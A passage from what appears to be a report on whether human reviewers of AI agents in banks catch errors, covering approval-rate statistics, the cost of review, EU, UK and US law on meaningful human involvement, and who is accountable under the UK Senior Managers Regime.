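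The direction in which the figures mislead matters for human review. If most of these agents only search and summarise, most banks have not yet faced the volume of items described in the queue models, and they still have time to measure their reviewers before they do. The low figure for autonomy does not show that reviewers have little work, because an agent that must ask before every action produces more items for people to check than one that acts alone. A bank could truthfully report low autonomy and still have badly overloaded reviewers.

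### What bank staff worry about

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, asked 230 people working in US banks which "human-centric factor" was the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. American Banker reported the answers.

| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias, defined as reviewers deferring to the AI instead of using independent judgement | 34% |
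| Misaligned incentives | 27% |
| Skills gap | 21% |
| Shadow AI (tools that staff use without approval) | 17% |

Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer had expected the skills gap or incentives to come first, and took the result to mean that people in the loop often defer to the AI. The result does not support that, because respondents chose the greatest risk and did not report how often reviewers defer. Someone could choose automation bias after seeing it every day or after reading one article about it. Every option was also a human weakness, so we cannot tell from the 34% whether bankers worry more about their reviewers than about bad data or the model itself, for example.

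The order of the top two answers could also be due to chance. About 78 people chose automation bias and 62 chose incentives, a lead of 7 percentage points. Even in a random sample of this size, that lead would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and a vendor's respondents are seldom a random sample. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in banks worrying about compliance, though that would apply to any of the four answers.

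The top two answers may describe much the same problem. Duffus points out that people whom a bank rewards for speed will probably defer to the AI and approve its output. A manager who sees this might call it automation bias or bad incentives. Training might help with automation bias, but fixing bad incentives requires the bank to change how it pays and judges its reviewers.

Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told American Banker that AI output is now so good that "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should." Hildebrand thinks human judgement matters most in risk and credit, where people still know more about what is going on. This is one banker's impression, but a candid one from someone whose job is to promote new technology.

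In the Cambridge survey, which covered risk more broadly, 60% of traditional financial institutions named the loss of human oversight as a top risk, compared with 42% of regulators. Regulators demand this oversight, but firms may worry more about losing it because they can see how their reviewers work.

### What supervisors want firms to specify

Mills warned that, as systems become more autonomous, firms will have to do more than say that someone is still "in the loop". They should specify five things, which the table applies to the customer who deposited $3,000 in cash ten times. The last two columns are illustrations and do not come from Mills.

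| What the firm must make clear | An answer that settles little | An answer a supervisor could test |
|---|---|---|
| What the person is expected to do | Review the agent's file | Decide whether the deposits are suspicious, after searching for linked accounts |
| What information they receive | The agent's summary | The summary, the transactions and the account records |
| When they can intervene | At any time | Before the alert closes or the bank files a report |
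| How the firm records challenge | In the case notes | In a separate field for each change or rejection, with the reason |
| How escalation works | Refer difficult cases upwards | A named senior investigator takes disputed cases within two days |

The list would have exposed the weakness in the Revlon payment, where three people had the authority to stop the transfer but no screen showed them how much money was leaving. GMAC would also have had to write down that Stephan's job was to compare a few figures and sign.

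None of the list's five points concerns time or the number of items per person, so a firm could answer all five well and still allow 3.6 minutes for a 12-minute check. The list also doesn't include a measured detection rate, so a firm could describe an excellent review process without ever finding out whether it works. The five points are still a reasonable minimum, but they come from a review, not from the FCA's rules.

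The FCA followed in October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It drew them from its supervision of firms, its discussions with the industry and its AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator's help. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a summary carried by LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), lists three subjects: the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. The FCA published the examples after a parliamentary committee had pressed it for practical guidance. Firms had welcomed the FCA's promise not to write special rules for AI, but had struggled to work out how the existing rules applied.

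Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the good and poor practices and have evidence ready. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Rundle (2026), in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap*). According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, other lawyers warn that the FCA may crack down on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. If Rundle and these lawyers are both right, a bank could be criticised for its human review before it has a clear standard to meet, and its own test results would be its best defence.

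In September, a narrower FCA exercise looked at advanced AI in cyber security. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that firms told the FCA human oversight remained critical as automation grew. The FCA's suggestions about what people need were more specific this time, and included clear ownership, access to information about the systems and review by specialists. It also pointed out that finding a vulnerability is less important than being able to understand the finding and act on it. The same is true of alerts, as Block found when better monitoring tools added to a backlog that its analysts could not clear.

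### What an approval rate can show

A bank that wants to produce evidence of human review will probably start with how often reviewers approve the agent's proposals, because it already has that number. Suppose three teams each handle 1,000 requests from an agent and approve 970.

| | Wrong requests | Wrong requests rejected | Correct requests rejected | Wrong requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
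| Team A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Team B | 100 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Team C | 5 | 1 | 29 | 4 |

All three teams approve 97% of their agent's decisions. Team A's review is perfect. Team B has a poor agent and misses most of its mistakes. Team C has an excellent agent, and most of the decisions the team rejects are correct. People could cite the 97% as proof either that the agent is reliable or that its reviewers are rubber-stamping.

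A trend in the approval rate is no easier to interpret. If approvals rise from 95% to 99% over a year, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading the requests. The rate also depends on which steps the agent submits for approval. If it starts requesting permission for trivial steps, such as opening a file, the easy approvals will raise the rate even if nothing has changed on the requests that matter. And if reviewers correct a draft before approving it, a simple log will record the approval but not the error they caught.

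The approval rate becomes useful once the bank has an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than the number of items they reject or correct, so

highest possible detection rate = share of items rejected or corrected ÷ share of items that are wrong.

If an audit finds that 2% of an agent's files are wrong, and reviewers reject or correct 0.5%, they are catching at most a quarter of the errors. The true share may be lower because some of the interventions may be mistakes, so this calculation can show that review is poor but not that it is good.

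A bank can also compare approval rates for files with different risk scores. If the scores are accurate, reviewers should object more often to the high-risk files. A team that approves 99% of both the riskiest and the safest files is probably not looking closely at either group.

### When checking takes longer than the work

But careful review can use up all the time the agent saved. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Hall said the bank is then probably spending more than if a person had prepared the documents.

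Hall's figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they show why a bank might shorten the human check. If the same documents take a person eight hours by hand, and the bank bought the agent to halve that, the agent and the check together can take only four hours. The agent already takes just three minutes, so the check would have to fall from 11 hours to just under four, a cut of almost two-thirds. A manager who has promised the saving will be tempted to make that cut regardless of its effect on the detection rate.

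Hall also describes commercial pressure to report the three minutes and ignore the hours people spend verifying the work. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms, and 76% of large ones, found it difficult to measure the value of their AI. This could have many causes, but a bank cannot know whether an agent saves anything unless it records how long reviewers spend on the agent's work.

Cutting back on review is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a check costs $12 (12 minutes at $60 an hour), reviewers catch 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the bank $5,000. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the average check prevents $40 of losses and is worth making. If a better version is wrong 0.1% of the time, the average check prevents only $4. Checking every item costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.3%, leaving aside the correct decisions that reviewers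 wrongly reverse.

This calculation requires a measured error rate, which the bank may be unable to update if it stops checking. It also has to include losses that fall on other people, since a wrongly refused loan may cost the applicant a great deal even when it costs the bank very little. Mills expects firms to automate routine, low-risk and reversible work fully and to keep human approval for cases such as disputed transactions and possible fraud. That division is sensible if the bank keeps checking samples of the automated work.

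Hall expects the pressure to remove human reviewers to continue even where review is worthwhile, because using both agents and reviewers costs more than using agents alone. "Everybody has a human in the loop right now," Hall said, but companies will always be tempted to remove them. A bank can cut back on review without announcing it. If it leaves vacancies unfilled while its agents' output doubles, reviewers have half as much time for each item, even if the bank's policy still requires a person to review every one.

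## What the law counts as human review

European and UK law distinguish between decisions that a person has weighed and those that a person has merely passed along, so a bank that keeps a person on every decision but halves the time for each may change the legal status of those decisions. US federal credit law makes no such distinction.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

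A bank may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it (the preamble mentions fraud monitoring as an example), or if the customer has given explicit consent. When the bank relies on contract or consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Article 22 therefore does not require a person in every loan decision. But a bank can avoid these conditions by involving a person in the decision, which gives it a reason to add a reviewer even if the reviewer catches no errors.

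The regulation does not define how much the person has to do. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities said that the involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). This clearly rules out a clerk who passes on every score unread, but it is much less clear whether it rules out a trained officer who spends three minutes on a file and agrees with the model 99% of the time.

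The largest recent penalty does not help answer that question. In October 2026, Dutch regulators announced a fine of about €825 million on Uber for suspending drivers' accounts automatically. Uber has appealed. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that the decisions were fully automated, so the case did not depend on the quality of anyone's review.

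### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and requested that it erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

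The dispute reached the EU Court of Justice (CJEU), which had to decide whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) works through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
- It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, so this was not in dispute.
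- It must significantly affect the person. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

The Court concluded that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, Article 22 would be easy to get around. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

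Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22. For a bank that relies on a human signature, the Court's reasoning matters more than the result. The Court looked at what usually happened after a low score, not at whether a loan officer had signed the refusal or how carefully. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the ruling depends on this factual finding, so a score that lenders treat as one consideration among several might not count as a decision.

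The Court did not say what percentage counts as "almost all cases". Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's cut-off and loan officers approve 10 of them. A 99% refusal rate seems to qualify, but it could come from officers who never opened the files or from officers who read every one and found the score nearly always right. The SCHUFA test does not distinguish between these situations. A bank could also look less dependent on the score by having officers overturn more refusals, even without a good reason to lend.

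It is unclear how far the ruling applies to a bank that builds its own model. The broad reading of "decision" would cover an internal score as well as a purchased one. But the Court was worried about a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another uses it, and a bank with its own model can explain the score itself. The Court also left open whether the lender's refusal is an automated decision. A cautious bank would assume that having an employee sign off on a decisive score gives little protection, and would make sure that one of the exceptions applies.

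The Court returned to credit assessments in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the secret to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave the credit agency four weeks to comply. An explanation may help applicants catch errors that a reviewer missed, because they know facts about their lives that the bank does not.

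### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the design of the system and the choice of reviewer. It classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. That category has an exception for AI that detects financial fraud and does not cover loans to companies, so most of the alert review described so far seems to fall outside these rules.

Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop such systems. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

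- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

This list is better than most because it recognises that a person with full authority may still defer to the machine. But the law requires providers to enable awareness of this tendency, and awareness may not change reviewers' behaviour much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals warned about a discriminatory AI followed that AI as often as others followed a fair one. A provider might try to comply by putting a notice on the screen, which would probably do little to help reviewers detect errors.

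Article 26 applies to deployers, which here means the banks that use the systems. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor how the system performs. "Support" arguably includes enough time per file, but the Act sets no workload limit and leaves banks free to organise their own resources.

For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Credit decisions have no such rule, and requiring a minimum number of reviewers might not help much, given that three people approved the mistaken Revlon payment.

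The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

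### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not.

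The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Since 5 February 2026, a UK bank has generally been free to make significant decisions automatically if it tells customers about them and lets customers make representations, reach a person and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls this a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK bank therefore has less reason than an EU bank to present an automated decision as a human one.

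The data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that a reviewer of automated decision-making (ADM) should assess the decision while the review can still change the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the authority to alter the decision. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should take into account the data behind the decision.

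The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should record what the reviewer did. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement, and designing the system does not count as involvement.

This creates difficulties for a bank with too few reviewers. The table applies the draft guidance to several ways of reviewing the fictional bank's 2,000 items a day, assuming they are credit card applications. The right-hand column is an interpretation, because no court has ruled on these arrangements.

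| How the bank reviews 2,000 applications a day | Likely status under the draft guidance |
|---|---|
| 67 trained reviewers spend 12 minutes on each, before the decision | Human decisions, if the reviewers weigh the data |
| 20 reviewers spend 3.6 minutes on each, before the decision | Doubtful; solely automated wherever the reviewer just applies the result |
| 20 reviewers examine the riskiest 600 and the rest go through | 600 human decisions and 1,400 automated ones |
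| Auditors recheck a sample after customers have their answers | All automated |
| A person looks only when a customer complains | All automated, though this provides one of the safeguards |

In the queue models, reviewing the riskiest 600 of 2,000 decisions caught almost twice as many errors as hurrying through all of them. Yet under the guidance, the other 1,400 decisions would count as automated, while a hurried check of all 2,000 might count as human involvement if it were well documented. A bank that wanted to avoid having its decisions classed as automated could therefore end up with the check that catches fewer errors.

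In the UK, the bank can instead accept that its decisions count as solely automated and offer the required safeguards, including review by a person on request. If 2% of the 1,400 daily applicants asked for this, the 28 requests would take 5.6 hours at 12 minutes each, or roughly one reviewer's day. This finds some errors with little staff time, but only those that customers notice and object to, so it misses cases where the bank wrongly approves customers or closes an alert about their money laundering.

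The same guidance gives a frozen bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant, because it affects the person's finances and may cause further problems. A freeze may be a nuisance to one customer but leave another unable to pay rent. The ICO advises banks to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell such cases apart. Many fraud decisions could therefore fall under the UK rules, even though the AI Act does not classify fraud detection as high-risk.

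The ICO has also examined what happens to human review under pressure, though in recruitment rather than banking. It engaged with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations*. Most of the employers believed that their hiring managers made the decisions and the software only supported them, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence to the contrary. When managers had large numbers of applications, they concentrated on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring ones.

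In one case study, a manager had been trained to review every candidate but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. So two applicants in the same batch can have different legal positions, depending on whether the reviewer read their file. The employers took part voluntarily, so the findings do not show how common the problem is. The setup closely resembles a bank's queue of alerts ranked by risk.

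Financial firms may be making the same mistake about their own systems. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites 2024 figures showing that 55% of UK financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Whether the rest of those automated applications have what the law counts as human review depends on how much the people involved do, which neither figure measures.

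The guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed at the end of May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the final version will inform a statutory code of practice. Banks can use the draft to see what the regulator thinks, but the statute contains only the short test.

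### The United States: reasons instead of a reviewer

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a US lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The rule does not require a person to look at the application.

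Human review matters in this system mainly because it affects which reasons the lender must give. The official commentary on Regulation B covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. The reasons must come from the score if the applicant failed at the scoring stage, or from what the reviewer actually considered if a person turned the applicant down after that stage. A lender that invented reasons for an officer's refusal would break the rule, however carefully the officer had read the file.

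Regulation B also sets a performance test for credit scoring models. To qualify as statistically sound, which allows a lender to use an applicant's age in limited ways, a scoring system must be periodically revalidated for its ability to predict. The rule calls any other method of assessing credit "judgmental" and sets no comparable test for it. A lender may therefore have to revalidate its model but not check the accuracy of the officers who override it.

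The American approach avoids rewarding token review, because adding a reviewer's signature does not release a lender from any duty. It also gives applicants reasons they can check, since someone refused over a missed payment knows whether they missed one. However, these federal rules give applicants no right to ask a person to reconsider, and accurate reasons do little to help someone whose circumstances the model could not take into account.

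Some states have gone further. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as passed, lets consumers appeal adverse decisions about lending, among other subjects, and requires human review of the appeal where technically feasible. It treats banks as compliant if their supervisors already apply substantially equivalent AI rules that include regular audits for discrimination. The legislature later postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis had asked lawmakers to revise the law when he signed it, so a lender should check the text now in force before relying on the 2024 terms.

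The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions impose duties from 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. The rules count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law covers, so the rules may affect a bank's hiring more than its lending.

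### No required headcount or detection rate

For credit decisions, none of these laws sets a minimum number of reviewers, a maximum number of files per person or a detection rate that reviewers must reach. Most of their requirements concern what a reviewer can do, such as understand the system, see the data and change the result. A bank can document all of these abilities before the reviewer has reviewed any files.

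Some provisions come close to requiring adequate reviewer capacity. The ICO's requirement of a real assessment in every case implies enough staff to carry one out, and its recruitment findings show that it will examine what managers did rather than rely on a training manual. An EU regulator could argue that a reviewer given 100 files a day lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. Either argument would require someone to bring a case and prove how the reviewers worked.

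The law gives even less support for measuring how well human review works. The AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure describes the system alone, not the outcome after a tired reviewer has approved its output. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier advice from the UK regulator that went a little further, suggesting that organisations monitor for reviewers who routinely agree with the system. Such monitoring can identify reviewers who need a closer look, but it cannot measure how many errors they catch.

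Lawmakers have reasons to avoid setting a fixed review time or detection rate. Twelve minutes may be far too long for reviewing a disputed card payment and far too short for a company's accounts. A required detection rate would also tempt banks to plant easy errors for reviewers to find. But a law could require a bank to measure its reviewers' performance, publish or report the method, and justify the result, without setting the same target for everyone.

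### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argued for something similar in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found three common approaches: restricting decisions made solely by machine, requiring that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm, and requiring human input to be meaningful.

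Green thinks all three approaches fail. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with superficial human involvement. Giving people discretion to override the algorithm does not help much if they reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. Requiring meaningful input assumes that people with suitable training, explanations and authority will recognise the algorithm's mistakes, and Green found little evidence that they do.

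Green also concludes from this that such rules can be worse than useless. An agency might hesitate to adopt an algorithm it knew to be unreliable or unfair. If the law assures everyone that a person will catch the errors, the agency can go ahead, and the flawed system gains legitimacy that the review does not justify. The reviewer is also a convenient person to blame when something goes wrong.

Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then examine the case and approve or reject it. Banks do not answer to voters, so the nearest equivalent for them would be a submission to their supervisor.

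A test of meaningful involvement can also expose bad review. The UK regulator used its test to tell employers that their supposedly human decisions were automated, which took away the legitimacy that Green worries about. This counts against the claim that oversight rules always protect flawed systems. Green's concern still partly stands, because a reviewer can be trained, attentive and free to disagree and still miss most errors, as participants in the coding experiment did with silent defects. If they had been deciding about people, their review might well have passed the legal test.

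Human judgement looks better in lenders' data than in the laboratory studies Green relied on. But the results vary widely between lenders, which strengthens the case for testing each arrangement.

The most serious problem with requiring proof before deployment is that banks rarely had to prove the old process worked either. If a bank must keep its human underwriters until it can show that reviewers catch an AI system's errors, applicants may get less accurate decisions for another year. A sensible version of Green's rule would require the bank to compare the whole new process with the old one, counting wrong refusals in both, and would let it start with a small randomised trial.

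People may also want a hearing for reasons unrelated to error detection. An applicant who has just lost a job may value the chance to explain this to someone who can change the answer, even if a model would decide as accurately. Article 22's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision protect that interest, so they shouldn't be judged by how many errors they catch. But these rights concern a person who listens when the customer asks, so they are a weak justification for having an employee the customer never sees approve a hundred files a day.

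A test before launch would also go out of date. Reviewers who catch 80% of planted errors in a quiet pilot may catch far fewer once the agent's output has tripled, and a new version of the agent may make different mistakes. A supervisor that adopted Green's approach would need to specify the workload that the test covered, and require the bank to repeat the test if it exceeded that workload or changed the system.

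## Who answers when a reviewed decision is wrong

Suppose an AI agent at a UK bank examines a market trader's cash deposits and recommends freezing the account. It has missed a branch note explaining that the trader recently took over a second stall. A reviewer reads the agent's summary and approves the freeze after 40 seconds. The bank finds the mistake and lifts the freeze nine days later. By then the trader has missed a rent payment, lost a week's stock and is £3,000 worse off.

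Nobody can sue or prosecute the agent for a wrong decision, because AI systems have no legal personality in the UK, as Mills notes, citing the Law Commission. Responsibility could instead fall on the bank, the senior manager in charge, the reviewer, the company that supplied the agent or the trader. They may have to pay compensation, face a fine or lose a job, and different parties may face different consequences.

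### The bank

The trader's claim is against the bank, whoever or whatever made the mistake. If the bank rejects the complaint, the trader can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and consumers or small businesses, free for the complainant. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and does not have to work out whether the agent or the reviewer was more at fault.

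A bank can commit an offence by moving money it suspects is criminal, so the courts give it some protection against customers' claims when it delays a payment. In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million over delayed transfers. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that HSBC would have to prove that it had really suspected money laundering. The High Court found in 2012 that the suspicion was genuine and dismissed the claim.

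Suspicion is an easy standard to meet, and a mistaken suspicion can still protect a bank, but someone at the bank has to hold it. If the reviewer spent 40 seconds on the trader's file, the bank might struggle to show that anyone there suspected the trader rather than simply accepting the software's output.

### The senior manager and reasonable steps

Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to penalise senior bankers for failures because committees shared the responsibility. The regime has applied to banks since 2016. A bank divides its main areas of business among named executives, the regulators approve their appointments, and a Statement of Responsibilities sets out what each executive answers for. One of these statements should therefore already name the person in charge of financial-crime controls at the trader's bank.

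That person is not liable for every mistake. To penalise a senior manager under the regime's "duty of responsibility", a regulator has to prove that:

- the bank broke a rule;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in question at the time;
- the manager did not take the steps that a regulator could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

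Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but moved the burden to the regulator in 2016.

One wrongly frozen account would probably not lead to a case against the senior manager. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything themselves. (SMCR is the regime's full abbreviation, which includes the certification of less senior staff.) They can delegate and outsource if they oversee the work and can show that they did. The case would be much stronger if reviewers approved most freezes in under a minute and the manager had seen a report of this and done nothing.

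### Where Mills expects the regime to strain

Mills examined how the regime would work for each of the five roles a person can have alongside AI. It works well when people use AI as a tool, work with it or decide on its recommendations, although in the last role they may need to challenge the output effectively. When people only approve actions that the AI has prepared, accountability is still clear but oversight is harder. When they only observe, firms will probably find it difficult to show that anyone had meaningful control.

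Mills blames this partly on models that are hard to understand and partly on model drift, where a system's performance changes after launch. A regulator might be unable to identify who was responsible in practice, or the responsible person might be unable to exercise control. Mills does not treat the strain as permanent, because future models might be easier to understand and better testing tools might help managers take reasonable steps.

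This is a forecast based largely on submissions and meetings, and no enforcement case supports it yet. No firm told Mills that the regime's accountability model should change, but that may be because firms prefer rules they know.

An outsider also cannot easily tell whether a reviewer is deciding or approving. Formally, the reviewer in the example decides whether to freeze the account, which puts the bank in the part of the range where the regime works well. But in 40 seconds, the reviewer can do little more than authorise what the agent has prepared. A bank could therefore move into the strained part of the range just by letting the volume of work grow, without changing its procedures.

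Mills also gives a reason to keep personal accountability. In a race to adopt AI, a firm might treat fines as a cost of growth, but an executive whose own career is at risk is less likely to do so.

### What the FCA expects, and what managers still do not know

On 24 November 2026 the FCA published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create, and what controls are needed in real time and under stress.

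The last requirement is the most useful for human review, because a manager who has tested reviewers only on an ordinary day has not shown that the control works during a wave of fraud.

The FCA also applies the Consumer Duty, its rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing rules require firms to monitor those outcomes and put problems right. For the trader's bank, this would mean finding out how many other customers' accounts it had wrongly frozen and compensating those customers without waiting for them to complain.

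These expectations apply existing rules, as the FCA had promised, but Parliament's Treasury Committee had wanted something more specific. In January 2026 it asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm consumers. The committee's report quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for such harm. In June, Aveni complained in *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) that the regulator had told managers they were responsible without telling them what this required. Aveni has a commercial interest because it sells products to compliance officers, but its complaint fairly reflected the committee's request.

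The FCA's October examples did not satisfy critics such as Rundle in Investment Week. The November expectations are clear about who is responsible, but as Albu describes them, they leave open how much testing of reviewers is reasonable.

The reasons for not fixing a review time or detection rate in law apply here too. The regulator also has to prove its case, so a manager does not carry all the risk of a vague rule. But the FCA could at least say, in one sentence, whether reasonable steps include measuring how many errors reviewers catch, because that is where managers most need an answer.

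### The supplier

Blaming the company that built the agent will do little to help a bank with its regulator, because the duties come with the bank's authorisation, and the supplier may not be authorised. If a bank could transfer its duties by contract, it could escape any rule it disliked by outsourcing the work to a company the regulator does not supervise. Albu reports that the FCA does not distinguish between systems a bank builds and systems it buys.

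The bank TSB is an example from before AI agents. In April 2018 it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by SABIS, a company in its group. The platform failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. Abarca had relied on SABIS's assurances that it was ready, without getting enough evidence for them. Most firms in the Bank of England's survey relied mainly on their AI suppliers' safety assurances, which could put their managers in a similar position.

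A contract can still move some of the cost to the supplier. If a faulty update leads the bank to freeze 5,000 accounts wrongly, and it pays each customer an average of £500, the total is £2.5 million. If the supplier has agreed to cover up to £1 million of such losses, the bank bears the other £1.5 million and the cost of handling the complaints. It also bears any fine, and FCA rules forbid firms to insure against FCA fines.

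The contract can also give the bank the information a manager needs to take reasonable steps. It can require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, hand over records of what the agent did and let the bank test the agent. A manager who learns of an update only when complaints arrive will find it hard to show that they had control.

Human review can weaken the bank's claim against the supplier. If the contract makes the bank responsible for checking every recommendation, the supplier can argue that the reviewer should have caught the mistake. The 40-second approval, which does nothing for the trader, then helps the supplier. A bank that knows its reviewers catch only some errors should say so during negotiations, before it signs a contract written as if they catch them all.

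The Treasury can bring a supplier under direct regulatory oversight if its failure could threaten the UK financial system. Mills explains that banks remain responsible for their suppliers even when this happens.

### The customer

The trader did nothing wrong and had no part in the freeze. Customers may be to blame when they use their own AI agents.

From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms made customers responsible for what outside AI agents do in their accounts, including the agents' mistakes. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that several of the largest US banks had recently tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep such agents out of customers' accounts altogether, and that some lawyers expect litigation.

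On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said regulators were reportedly asking whether lenders were unfairly trying to hold customers liable. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) said California was examining major banks' terms. The examination does not establish that the terms are unlawful. It also concerns agents that customers bring to the bank, so it would not affect who answers for the trader's freeze.

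The legal difficulty comes from US rules on electronic payments, which Congress set in 1978. If a thief takes money from a customer's account and the customer reports it promptly, the customer usually loses no more than $50, and the bank cannot remove that protection by contract. But a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave account access to the person who made it. It is unclear how this applies to software that had permission to log in and then paid the wrong company. A bank would argue that the customer authorised the payment by giving the software access, but the customer could reply that nobody authorised that particular payment.

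Customers who use AI agents also become reviewers. According to Business Quarter, the FCA tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or let an agent act within set limits. Someone who gets 30 approval requests a day on a phone may soon approve them as quickly as the bank's reviewer did, but without training or access to the agent's records.

### The United States and Singapore

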